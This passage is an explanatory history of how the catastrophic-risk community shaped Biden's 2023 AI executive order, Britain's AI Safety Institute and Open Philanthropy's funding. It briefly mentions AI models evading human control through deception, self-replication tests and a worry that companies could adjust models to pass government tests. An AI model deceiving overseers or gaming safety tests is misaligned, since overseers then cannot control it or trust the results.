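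The links to OpenAI were older. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI came with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time. He left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy and was by then at CSET, joined it the same year.

These ties let people worried about catastrophe learn what the companies were building and sometimes change what the companies did. *Frontier AI Regulation*, which company staff helped to write, is a public example of the two groups working together. The ties also made it harder for officials to judge how much independent support an idea had. A senator who heard similar advice from OpenAI, Anthropic, RAND and CSET might have thought that four institutions had independently reached the same conclusion, when some of their staff had been colleagues or had relied on the same funder.

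The overlap doesn't mean the community worked for the companies. Neither the pause letter nor Bourgon's proposed international coalition would have helped OpenAI sell anything.

A board seat did not guarantee control either. On 17 November 2023, between the sixth and seventh Insight Forums, Toner and three other OpenAI directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Almost all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman was back as chief executive within five days, and Toner left the board.

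## How did catastrophic-risk proposals enter the 2023 US executive order?

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave the catastrophic-risk community much of what it wanted. It required the largest AI developers to tell the government what they were training and how their safety tests went. But it did not make them get permission to train or release a model, as licensing would have. These ideas most likely reached the order through people the White House already knew. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, and one of his colleagues took jobs there in 2021, and RAND, which Matheny later ran, advised officials as they drafted the order.

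### What section 4 required

Most of the provisions on catastrophe in the executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), are in section 4, which deals with dual-use foundation models. The order defines these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are good at, or could easily be modified to be good at, tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception, which had been the community's central fear for two decades.

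The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting information from developers. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents some power over industry for national defence. Developers had to report any training they were doing or planning, who held the model's weights, and how they protected the training and the weights from intruders. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Until the government wrote its own testing guidance, developers had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication, so a company that had run no such tests would apparently have had no results to report.

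| What somebody had to report | Interim threshold | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | More than 10^26 operations | Developer |
| Training a model mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Developer |
| A large computing cluster | Capacity of 10^20 operations a second in one data centre | Whoever acquired, developed or held it |
| A foreign customer's training run | More than 10^26 operations, on a cluster of that size | US cloud provider, under a rule that Commerce had to propose |

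An operation here is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. A cluster at the threshold, running at its full theoretical speed, would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, presumably because a small specialised model might still help someone design a pathogen. All these numbers were interim, and the Commerce Secretary could replace them as the technology changed. Better algorithms have since made the 10^26 threshold a weaker guide to what a model can do.

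The cloud rules aimed to stop foreign hackers from renting American computers to train dangerous models. Cloud providers would have to report large training runs and make sure foreign resellers checked their customers' identities. The rules extended an order President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office.

Section 4 also covered companies that make DNA to order, since a customer could ask for part of a dangerous virus. The White House science office had 180 days to write a framework encouraging these companies to screen the sequences and the buyers. Federal agencies that fund biology research would then require the researchers they funded to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. A supplier could still ignore it, but would lose those customers.

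The order thus answered most of the practical questions that the pause letter had left open seven months earlier.

### From CSET to the White House

Matheny (2023) told a Senate committee that he had held technology posts at the National Security Council and the White House science office. He served from March 2021 to June 2022, leaving five months before ChatGPT's release and 16 months before the order. Any influence he had on the order's text came from outside government or through people he had brought in.

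One of those people was Ben Buchanan, who had directed CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) used documents obtained under the Freedom of Information Act to show that Matheny hired Buchanan through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act and asked him to help with AI policy. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, so unlike a Horizon fellow, he cost the White House money.

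Buchanan stayed after Matheny left. According to an interview on Audioboom, he became the president's special adviser on AI in June 2023, while the White House was preparing the order. He was therefore the most direct link between CSET and the White House during the drafting, but the documents concern his hiring and do not show which parts of the order he wrote or changed. The Washington Examiner credits him mainly with the restriction of chip exports to China.

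Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff", and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. He described his life's work as keeping the United States ahead of China in AI and making the technology safe and trustworthy. Many national security officials with no connection to effective altruism would describe their aims the same way, so his years at CSET are weak evidence that he belonged to the catastrophic-risk community.

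Before joining RAND, Jeff Alstott was an assistant director at the White House science office and a director at the National Security Council. Earlier, he managed research programmes at an intelligence agency that Matheny once led. When RAND advised on the order, at least two of its senior people had experience of how the White House worked, and a man Matheny had hired was advising the president on AI.

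### What did RAND contribute?

The strongest claim about RAND comes from a December 2023 Politico article. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited it nine months later in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to Cruz, Politico reported that RAND's senior information scientist (Alstott's title) and some colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4.

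RAND acknowledged some of this. According to Cruz's letter, Matheny said a few days before Biden signed the order that RAND had helped the White House draft it. A RAND spokesperson later described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. Both descriptions can be true, because officials can treat even several pages of proposed text from an outside expert as a first suggestion. None of RAND's drafts seems to be public, so outsiders cannot check how much of its wording survived revision by government lawyers and departments.

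It was normal for the federal government to ask RAND for help, since RAND ran four research centres for it, including one for the Department of Homeland Security. Good Morning America reported that this department and Commerce led the work on national security recommendations for the president's AI policy. Officials would probably have asked RAND for technical advice even if Open Philanthropy had never funded it, but without Matheny and Alstott they might have heard less about the training of frontier models.

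### Did the order adopt all six of Alstott's recommendations?

The best public evidence of what RAND's staff wanted is Alstott's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023, six weeks before Biden signed the order. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott 2023), he made six recommendations, speaking for himself and not for RAND. Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six".

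Cruz's letter is partisan. He sent it seven weeks before a presidential election, called the government's safety standards "woke", and accused the administration of using AI rules to restrict speech. But he cited both the testimony and the order, so anyone can check the claim.

| Alstott's recommendation | What the order required | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Operators of large clusters should report them, secure them and check who uses them for very large computations | Reports on clusters, and checks on foreign cloud customers only | Partial |
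| Developers of models above 10^26 operations should have to protect them from theft | Developers above 10^26 operations had to report how they protected them | Partial |
| Independent assessors should examine these models before, during and after training, and unsafe ones could be held back | Developers had to report the results of their own tests | Weak |
| Companies and government should have a safe harbour for sharing safety problems | No such scheme | None |
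| Sellers of synthetic DNA, and of the machines that make it, should have to know their customers | A framework encouraging customer screening, backed by conditions on research funding | Partial |
| Sellers should have to screen genetic material above a certain length, such as 50 base pairs | The same framework, with no length specified | Partial |

Cruz's claim is wrong as stated. The order covered five of Alstott's six subjects but required less on each than Alstott had asked for. Public Citizen's *EO on AI* lists 112 tasks that the order set, and none is the safe harbour in Alstott's fourth recommendation. The closest provision in section 4 is a board on AI in critical infrastructure that would advise the government on security and incidents.

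The closest match is the number 10^26, which appears in both documents. In September, Alstott described it as several times more computation than anyone had yet used to train an AI system. He and the White House are unlikely to have chosen the same figure independently. But the testimony doesn't show who had it first, because officials had been working on the order for months by then. He could have been repeating a number he had seen in a draft, or one he had suggested.

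The figures for clusters are further apart. Alstott proposed that operators should have to report clusters of, for example, 10,000 advanced chips. Nvidia's best chip in 2023 could perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers usually used for training, so the order's threshold of 10^20 meant about 100,000 of them. Whoever in government set that threshold either rejected Alstott's figure or never had it.

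The order let officials see the test results but did not include independent assessment, which was the biggest loss for anyone who wanted licensing. Alstott had proposed licensing to congressional staff that April. He told the subcommittee that the government could check certain models and give each "a green light or a red light", according to the hearing transcript, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023). One likely reason the order did less is that a president can use only the powers Congress has already granted, and demanding information under the Defense Production Act was legally safer than using it to forbid a company from releasing software.

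Congress was unlikely to supply the missing power. Senator Mitt Romney said at the same hearing that AI frightened him more than it encouraged him, and that he understood about half of the witnesses' recommendations. He did not expect senators to work out the stages of AI development and write a bill with safeguards for each: "It is just not going to happen." Executive action was therefore the faster option, and people who had recently worked in the White House were well placed to help with it.

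Comparing the order with Alstott's testimony may also understate the community's influence. The order set a lower threshold for biological models and mentioned models that escape human control, neither of which was in his six recommendations.

### How much of the order came from elsewhere?

Most of the order had little to do with catastrophe. Public Citizen sorted its 112 tasks under the order's own headings.

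| Subject | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | 28 | 25% |
| Government's own use of AI, including hiring | 26 | 23% |
| Innovation and competition | 18 | 16% |
| Equity and civil rights | 12 | 11% |
| Consumers, patients, passengers and students | 10 | 9% |
| Leadership abroad | 7 | 6% |
| Workers | 5 | 4% |
| Privacy | 5 | 4% |
| Implementation | 1 | 1% |

Only 13 of the 28 safety tasks in Public Citizen's count, or 12% of all tasks in the order, concern testing standards, reports on models and clusters, cloud customers, or chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The other safety tasks include labelling AI-generated content and advising banks on cybersecurity. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) divides the order more finely, into 150 requirements, and places 23 of them (15%) in a slightly wider group that also covers critical infrastructure. In Public Citizen's count,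 32 tasks concern civil rights, consumers, workers and privacy, more than the whole safety section.

These tasks varied greatly in importance. One required the most powerful AI companies to report to the government, and another told an agency to host a technology competition. Stanford HAI found that 90% of the safety section's requirements had a fixed deadline, compared with 64% of those on civil rights and 50% of those on workers. Its earlier research on AI orders had found that agencies were considerably more likely to carry out tasks with deadlines. So the community's subjects probably accounted for about an eighth of the order's tasks and rather more of officials' attention in the first few months.

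Much of the pressure on the White House came from groups with priorities other than catastrophic risk. Boak and O'Brien reported in *Biden signing new AI order* (2023) that civil rights and labour groups pressed the administration to address harms that AI was already causing. The American Civil Liberties Union, for example, met officials to argue that technology companies should be held accountable for their algorithms. Biden met civil society advocates in San Francisco in June and told them to take as long as they needed.

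Biden's own interest seems to have mattered a lot. Levy (2024) reports in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar* that Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, brought a laptop into the Oval Office in March 2023 to show him what the new AI could do. He also saw faked pictures of himself and his dog, and heard that a program could copy a voice from three seconds of recording. Boak and O'Brien traced the order's labelling provisions to his worry about fakes. His final meeting on the text ran 70 minutes instead of 30, in a week when he was also dealing with the war between Israel and Hamas and a mass shooting in Maine.

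Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, oversaw national AI policy, according to *Bruce Reed*, a short biography from Tech Policy Press. Reed recalled watching the latest "Mission: Impossible" film with Biden at Camp David, in which an AI villain sinks a submarine and kills the crew. He said that Biden came away with more to worry about. The anecdote is a bit too neat to explain a policy, but it shows that a president could come to worry about AI escaping control without reading a think tank's report.

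### Did RAND have a conflict of interest?

Cruz argued that the order protected established AI companies and that RAND had close ties to them. Several of these ties were real. Matheny was one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company. Cruz's letter cites an announcement dated 19 September 2023, so Matheny belonged to the trust while the White House was preparing the order. Tasha McCauley, who worked part-time at RAND, sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023.

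The letter also mentions $16 million that Open Philanthropy gave RAND for AI work in 2023. This is the sum of two gifts that Matheny could spend as he chose. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* describes the first, $5.5 million for a training programme and a research fund. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* dates the second, $10.5 million, to October 2023. Luke Muehlhauser, who was on Anthropic's board, recommended both.

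Biden signed the order in the same month as the October gift, an awkward coincidence, but the gift came too late to pay for most of the work on the order. Matheny divided the October money among technology policy training, RAND's graduate school, research on China and a fund for research on emerging technology. The first gift could have paid for time spent advising the White House, although neither grant description mentions the order.

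Cruz made other inaccurate claims. He called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, but its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. Moskovitz did have a stake in Anthropic. According to the Washington Examiner, he transferred it to his charity in 2025, when it was reportedly worth about $500 million, to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Cruz also wrote that section 4 let officials monitor every company developing an AI model or even thinking about it, but the interim threshold was so high that, according to Alstott, nobody had yet trained a model that reached it.

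The same threshold weakens the argument that the order helped the leading companies, because they would be among the first required to report, while a start-up training a small model would not have to.

A conflict of interest depends on someone's position, though, and can exist even when their advice is good. Officials reading RAND's drafts needed to know that its president helped oversee one of the companies they were about to regulate. It is unclear whether RAND told them. Finding out would do more to settle the complaint than further argument about whom the order favoured. Cruz asked RAND to reply by 27 September 2024, explaining its part in the drafting and naming everyone who had worked on it. No reply from RAND seems to be public.

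### Would the provisions have appeared anyway?

Some of section 4 would probably have been in the order even without the catastrophic-risk community. The order built on the voluntary commitments AI companies had made in July, and its cloud rules extended an earlier Trump order. The DNA-screening framework could draw on existing government guidance, and people who disagreed about AI's risks supported it. At the September hearing, CSET's executive director, Dewey Murdick, doubted that chatbots added much to the danger of biological weapons, because the information was already easy to find, but he thought screening DNA orders was probably a higher priority.

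Alstott was more worried about chatbots, but he could not say how much they helped with planning a biological attack. RAND had not finished its experiment comparing how quickly teams with and without AI could plan one. So the White House decided to collect the results of AI model tests related to biological weapons before it had good evidence about the size of the risk. That seems sensible, since one purpose of a reporting requirement is to gather such evidence.

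The community's most likely contribution to the order was the compute thresholds. In July, the White House had described the models it was concerned about only as more powerful than those already on the market, which would have been hard to enforce as a legal test. By October, it had a numerical threshold that a company could check before it started training. Muehlhauser and *Frontier AI Regulation* had both suggested using training computation in this way, as had others in the field. Without their work, the White House would probably still have asked the largest companies for their safety results, but under a vaguer definition and perhaps without reports on computing clusters.

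The field's preparation in earlier years probably mattered more than anything RAND wrote in 2023. If RAND had sent nothing, an official could still have found the idea of a compute threshold in published papers, and Buchanan would still have been in the White House. The drafts therefore mainly saved time, which was valuable because the president had told his staff that they couldn't "move at a normal government pace". If the field had never existed, officials would have had neither the papers nor several of the people who understood them.

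### What happened to the order

The Commerce Department began using the Defense Production Act in January 2024. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said companies would have to tell the government whenever they trained a new large language model and share their safety data. On 29 January, Reed convened the White House AI Council, where agencies reported on their first 90 days of work (White House, 2024). The administration counted the reporting requirement as implemented, but Stanford HAI, which tracked each requirement, could confirm only that it was in progress because the Commerce Department had not said which companies had to comply.

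Most of what the order created depended on who was president. An April 2024 RAND paper, which Cruz quoted in his letter, warned that a new president could overturn the order and suggested that Congress consider something more permanent. Congress did not act in time. The order had lasted less than 15 months when Trump revoked it through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to a note to the US Code reproduced by CounselStack.

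Three days later Trump signed Order 14179, which told officials to review every policy, regulation and other action taken under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* describes this more strongly, as an instruction to end all of Biden's measures regulating advanced models. Either way, the president no longer required developers to report their training runs. Commerce had proposed the rule on foreign cloud customers in January 2024 but does not seem to have finalised it.

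Some institutions and ideas outlasted the order. The Commerce Department had set up the US AI Safety Institute to help carry out the order. The Trump administration kept the institute running and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Trump also kept the policy of DNA screening that the order had called for, telling the White House science office in May 2025 to revise or replace the screening framework.

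By June 2026 Trump had moved part of the way back. His Order 14409 directed agencies to evaluate AI's most advanced cyber capabilities and to create a clearinghouse for information about software vulnerabilities (Hickok, 2026, *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the order an important step (Fortune, 2026). The clearinghouse is narrower than the safe harbour Alstott proposed in 2023, which would have covered any safety problem a developer found in its models, but it is closer to his fourth recommendation than anything in Biden's order.

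## What role did the community play in Britain's response?

The catastrophic-risk community supplied some of the staff, advisers and partner organisations when the British government built a team that could test the newest AI models. The community did not get a law obliging companies to cooperate with that team. Hardly anyone in the government understood these models in 2023. When the technology investor Ian Hogarth took charge of its AI taskforce in June, he found one researcher with experience of frontier models in a department of about 1,500 civil servants. By the following May the team had more than 30 technical researchers.

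### From a growth policy to a safety summit

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government began 2023 with light regulation. Its March white paper told existing regulators to oversee the use of AI in their own sectors and left the development of models alone. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history by staff of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), ministers thought it "premature" to make rules for large language models. The government then announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, meant mainly to give Britain its own AI capabilities and help people adopt the technology. The decision to spend the money mostly on safety came later.

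On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. The joint statement in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", and that the companies agreed to work with the taskforce. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak surprised his visitors by turning from the economy to the dangers of AI, asked why they had signed the extinction statement, and got each of them to promise access to new models before release. The extinction statement was not published until 30 May, so either Sunak had seen it early or TIME's sources conflated two conversations.

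In June Sunak announced the summit and appointed Hogarth to chair the taskforce. Hogarth had signed the pause letter and argued in print that governments could slow the race to artificial general intelligence. With his appointment, the taskforce's purpose shifted from adoption towards safety. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* describes a body modelled on the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce, with delegated authority and a chair who reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

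Credit for the summit is hard to assign. A House of Lords committee had proposed a global meeting on AI ethics in 2018. Ritchie and colleagues write that the three chief executives also argued for a British summit when they met Sunak, whereas in TIME's account Sunak invited them to one he was already planning. The community's clearest contribution at this stage was probably the extinction statement. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) described policymakers as "in a state of panic" over it when Sunak announced his plan.

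### Who advised and who joined

In June, Hogarth found only one researcher in the department, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join in April. Hogarth measured progress by adding up his team's years of frontier AI research experience, so early headcounts are hard to recover.

| Date | Technical researchers | Combined experience |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 years |
| September 2023 | Not published | Over 50 years |
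| October 2023 | Not published | 150 years |
| Early February 2024 | 23 | 168 years |
| May 2024 | More than 30 | Not published |

The February figures average about seven years per researcher. If the average was the same earlier, the team had about seven people in September and 20 by the summit. In *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) aimed for 50 to 60 people by the end of 2024. The last figure in the table comes from the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*.

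Several early recruits came from the community's organisations. The first progress report from Hogarth's team, by then called the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), listed researchers with experience at Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, as well as DeepMind and Microsoft. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who worked on AI alignment, helped plan the research. Yarin Gal, a machine learning professor at Oxford, became research director.

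The advisory board was more mixed. Its first seven members included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, but also the director of GCHQ (Britain's signals intelligence agency), two other national security officials and a family doctor. The vice-chair was Matt Clifford, a technology investor who was helping to organise the summit. By late October the taskforce had 11 partner organisations. Four of them (ARC Evals, Redwood Research, Apollo Research and the Center for AI Safety) belonged fairly clearly to the community. Another was RAND, where Jeff Alstott's team took part.

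GovAI had the best claim to have prepared for the policy attention of 2023. Markus Anderljung, its head of policy, had spent part of 2022 on secondment to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work. GovAI's *Annual Report 2023* says that it sent memos to British officials, lent staff to the technology department and spoke at the summit. Some graduates of its three-month research fellowships later joined the new institute. GovAI was small. McAleese had counted the equivalent of ten full-time staff there in 2022, and it had 25 staff, including operations, by May 2024. It spent $3.9 million in 2023, about a thirtieth of what the government had set aside for the taskforce.

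GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, wrote in the same report that governments felt pressure to act but that "concrete policy proposals are in short supply". Even in Britain, where the community had some of its best contacts, it could more easily supply people than draft legislation.

The role of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London is less well documented. Jess Whittlestone, who worked there, co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* with Anderljung and others, and in 2023 she proposed a scheme for AI developers to share information with the British government. Jade Leung, another co-author, joined the taskforce in October from OpenAI, where she had led governance work, and became the institute's chief technology officer the next year.

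### Why a small network could matter more in Britain

A British prime minister with a majority in Parliament can reorganise the government's work quickly. Sunak put the taskforce inside an existing department, so he did not need Parliament to create a new agency. The department's top civil servant answered for its spending, and the usual Treasury controls applied. Sunak also released one of his senior aides, Ollie Ilott, to run the taskforce. So advocates only had to persuade Sunak and a few people around him to get a budget, a director and access to the AI companies. In Washington, advocates who wanted lasting funding or new legal powers had to persuade Congress as well.

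Sunak also had a reason to take up AI safety. He said in June that Britain could be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". Ritchie and colleagues point out that Britain lacks America's direct influence over AI companies, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight. It could still host a summit and test models, and DeepMind was based in London.

The plan for an institute also required less agreement than a law would have, because people could want the tests whether or not they believed the warnings. Hogarth quoted support from Yann LeCun, one of the best-known AI researchers, who hoped the institute would bring hard data to a field full of "wild speculations".

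Adding five specialists to a department that has one changes it a lot. This probably explains more of the community's influence than the quality of its policy ideas does. Anderljung was working in the Cabinet Office only a few months before the white paper, which still rejected rules for models. The community's influence grew when the government needed technical staff, which it had not needed a year earlier.

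### How the British and American institutes compared

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. According to TIME, the British institute had about ten times the budget of the American one.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The taskforce, which began in spring 2023 | The Commerce Department, November 2023 |
| Access to unreleased models | Promised by three companies in May 2023 | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 |
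| Legal power to demand information | None | Commerce could require reports under Biden's order, until January 2025 |

Britain had the money and the people, while for about a year the United States had the stronger legal power. The British approach depended on staying friendly with the companies, as the first negotiations showed. Sunak had announced "early or priority access" before anyone had worked out what it meant. In the summer of 2023, officials asked for model weights, which would have let them study the models much more deeply. The department was only starting to hire people who could have told them they didn't need the weights. The companies refused. Officials then realised that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, dropped the request, and admitted privately that they should never have made it.

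They did better on secrecy. Some researchers feared that a company watching the tests could adjust its model to pass them. The companies agreed not to keep logs or make individual testers identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type in classified information. To test whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, for example, they could ask about a harmless one that required the same skills.

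By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jack Clark of Anthropic had expected a government testing body to go badly wrong, but said that this one moved as fast as a start-up. Praise from a company whose models the institute tests is a mixed recommendation, and TIME noted that the institute often kept private both its results and whether anyone had acted on them. Outsiders could see that the institute was competent, but they could not tell whether it had made any model safer.

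### Did the summit narrow the agenda?

Sunak wanted the summit to take the most severe risks seriously. Two weeks before it, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported that he was pressing other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". Critics thought this emphasis on frontier models diverted effort from harms that people already suffered to speculative dangers.

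They also asked who had chosen the emphasis. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) called Christiano an effective altruism "evangelist" and listed his ties. He had been working at OpenAI and advising Open Philanthropy when Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant to OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky was now advising Christiano's Alignment Research Center, the parent of ARC Evals. The department did not answer when Byline Times asked whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), by the campaign group The Citizens, made a similar complaint about Clifford, whose company's investors included two founders of DeepMind.

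The taskforce had already said that its appointments would follow the department's normal rules on conflicts of interest. The organisers responded to criticism of the agenda mainly through the summit's programme. In its second progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) promised demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress, and announced that it had recruited Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on AI's social harms. The declaration that 28 countries and the EU signed at Bletchley also covered everyday harms, and the passage quoted in *After the Summit* (2023) mentions fairness, bias, privacy and human rights.

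This is only a partial answer, because societal harm was one subject out of four, and in February 2024 Hogarth wrote that he and Chowdhury would "find other ways of collaborating", partly so that she could concentrate on other projects. The institute did keep a team on societal impacts, under the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield. The critics were right that severe risks came first, but "distant" did not describe all of those risks well. In November 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cited headlines about AI agents hacking governments and terrorists trying to use language models as weapons. Loss of human control remains much more disputed.

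The summit did well as diplomacy. Some Conservatives had objected to inviting China, but it signed the declaration alongside the United States. Nine companies agreed to let governments test their next models. In *After the Summit*, Hawes and Hall (2023) judged the summit more of a success than many had expected, while noting that it left things out.

### What had lasted by late 2026

The institute, which ministers renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, has outlasted the premierships of Sunak and his Labour successor, Keir Starmer. Its directors wrote publicly to the current prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the end of November 2026. By December 2025, Leung had become the prime minister's AI adviser as well as the institute's technology chief, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri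 credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and count similar bodies in ten other countries.

The summits continued in Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025. In Seoul, leading companies promised to write safety frameworks for their most powerful models. Bengio chaired an international scientific report on AI safety that the Bletchley meeting had commissioned. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* praises these results but describes the series as improvised and in need of a more formal structure.

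Britain did not go on to adopt binding rules for frontier models. Shortly before Bletchley, Sunak said that companies should not be "marking their own homework", but also that Britain would not "rush to regulate". In February 2024 his government accepted that every country would eventually want mandatory rules, but kept its existing approach. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience replied that waiting had drawbacks too, since harms would go unaddressed and other countries would set the terms.

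Labour looked more promising to people who wanted an AI law. Peter Kyle, its technology spokesman, had criticised Sunak for inaction after Bletchley, and the party's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Once in office, Kyle stressed that some of these companies outspent the British state on innovation and that ministers should approach them with humility. A year after the election the government had still not legislated, and Ritchie and colleagues suggest that it feared losing foreign investment.

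Parliament does not seem to have passed such a law since, either. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced new protective measures. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, wrote that they included legislative "tweaks" and a new system for responding to incidents. That month Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grew. The institute still cannot compel a company to hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that its access, which depends on the companies' goodwill, has come under threat.

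## Why did the main funder spend slowly before 2023?

The shortage of people that governments ran into in 2023 was partly a result of earlier spending decisions. Open Philanthropy had been making grants on AI governance since about 2015. In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran that programme, wrote that it had struggled to find good enough grants to spend "as quickly as we'd like to". Giving his personal view, he explained that very few people shared its concerns, that nobody agreed on which policies would do more good than harm, and that the research that might settle the matter was hard to outsource.

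### Where the money went

*Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, which Muehlhauser wrote for Open Philanthropy in late 2020, lists 37 grants that the funder had made at least partly to influence AI governance. Many of these grants also paid for technical research or work on other risks, so he guessed what share of each went to governance. The table adds only those later grants that were clearly about governance, so its figures from 2021 onwards are minimums.

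| Year | Grants | Over 90% for governance | To CSET | Other large awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| 2016 | 4 | 1 | – | – |
| 2017 | 6 | 3 | – | OpenAI, $30 million (partly for governance) |
| 2018 | 7 | 3 | – | – |
| 2019 | 2 | 1 | $55 million | – |
| 2020 | 17 | 14 | – | – |
| 2021 | At least 3 | – | $46.9 million | – |
| 2022 | At least 9 | – | – | MIT, $13.3 million; CNAS, $4.8 million; Rethink Priorities, $2.7 million |
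| 2023 | At least 4 | – | – | RAND, $16 million; Horizon, $11.8 million; GovAI, $3 million |

CSET, the Georgetown think tank, received about $102 million in less than three years. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University* records the five-year, $55 million grant that launched it in January 2019. Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021. That August it recommended another $38.9 million over three years, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. CSET announced the August increase as $42 million, and neither side explained the difference. Politico's total of $97 million equals $55 million plus $42 million, so it seems to omit the $8 million from January 2021.

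Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET equal about 30% of the $336 million it had given to AI safety of all kinds, based on figures in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025. CSET had more than 50 full-time staff by 2021, but McAleese counted only ten full-time equivalents working on catastrophic risk there in 2022. Open Philanthropy's largest investment in AI governance therefore funded a respected technology think tank in Washington, but only a modest number of people concerned mainly with catastrophic risk.

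The yearly figures vary widely because a five-year grant is counted in full in a single year. Spread evenly over its term, the first CSET grant was worth $11 million a year. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* fitted a straight line to the funder's annual AI totals from 2015 to 2021, including technical research, and found a rise of about $9 million a year after inflation. The line explained only 42% of the variation. With seven data points, a slope that steep would occur by chance about one time in nine even if there were no trend, so it is hard to say whether annual spending was rising before ChatGPT.

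"Slow" therefore means slow by Open Philanthropy's own standard, not compared with another funder such as the short-lived FTX Future Fund. Open Philanthropy wanted to make more grants but couldn't find enough that met its threshold of expected benefit per dollar. For its other programmes, the threshold had traditionally been benefits worth about 100 times the cost, and by 2021 Muehlhauser put it nearer 1,000 times. The threshold for AI was still under discussion. If a proposal fell short, Open Philanthropy gave the money to another cause or kept it for later, so turning down a mediocre think tank seemed to save money for better uses.

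Staff time also limited spending. Muehlhauser wrote in 2020 that annual spending depended on how much time staff could give to the subject, and especially on which opportunities they happened to find that year. Few staff worked on funding technical research. Ajeya Cotra, who began making grants in November 2022, was at one point the only person at the funder who worked mainly on this.

### Too few people who shared the concern

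Muehlhauser estimated that the world had a few thousand committed longtermists. There were about 6,500 active effective altruists, and 40% of respondents to a 2019 survey named the long-term future as their top cause, which gives about 2,600 people. By comparison, the United States alone had about 700,000 registered Libertarian voters. Only some of the 2,600 were interested in AI governance, and fewer still had useful experience.

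As a result, most of the governance grants supported people who, as far as Muehlhauser knew, weren't longtermists and might never have heard of longtermism. That widened the choice of grantees, but a funder can't rely on such people to pursue its goals unprompted, so it has to know what it wants from them.

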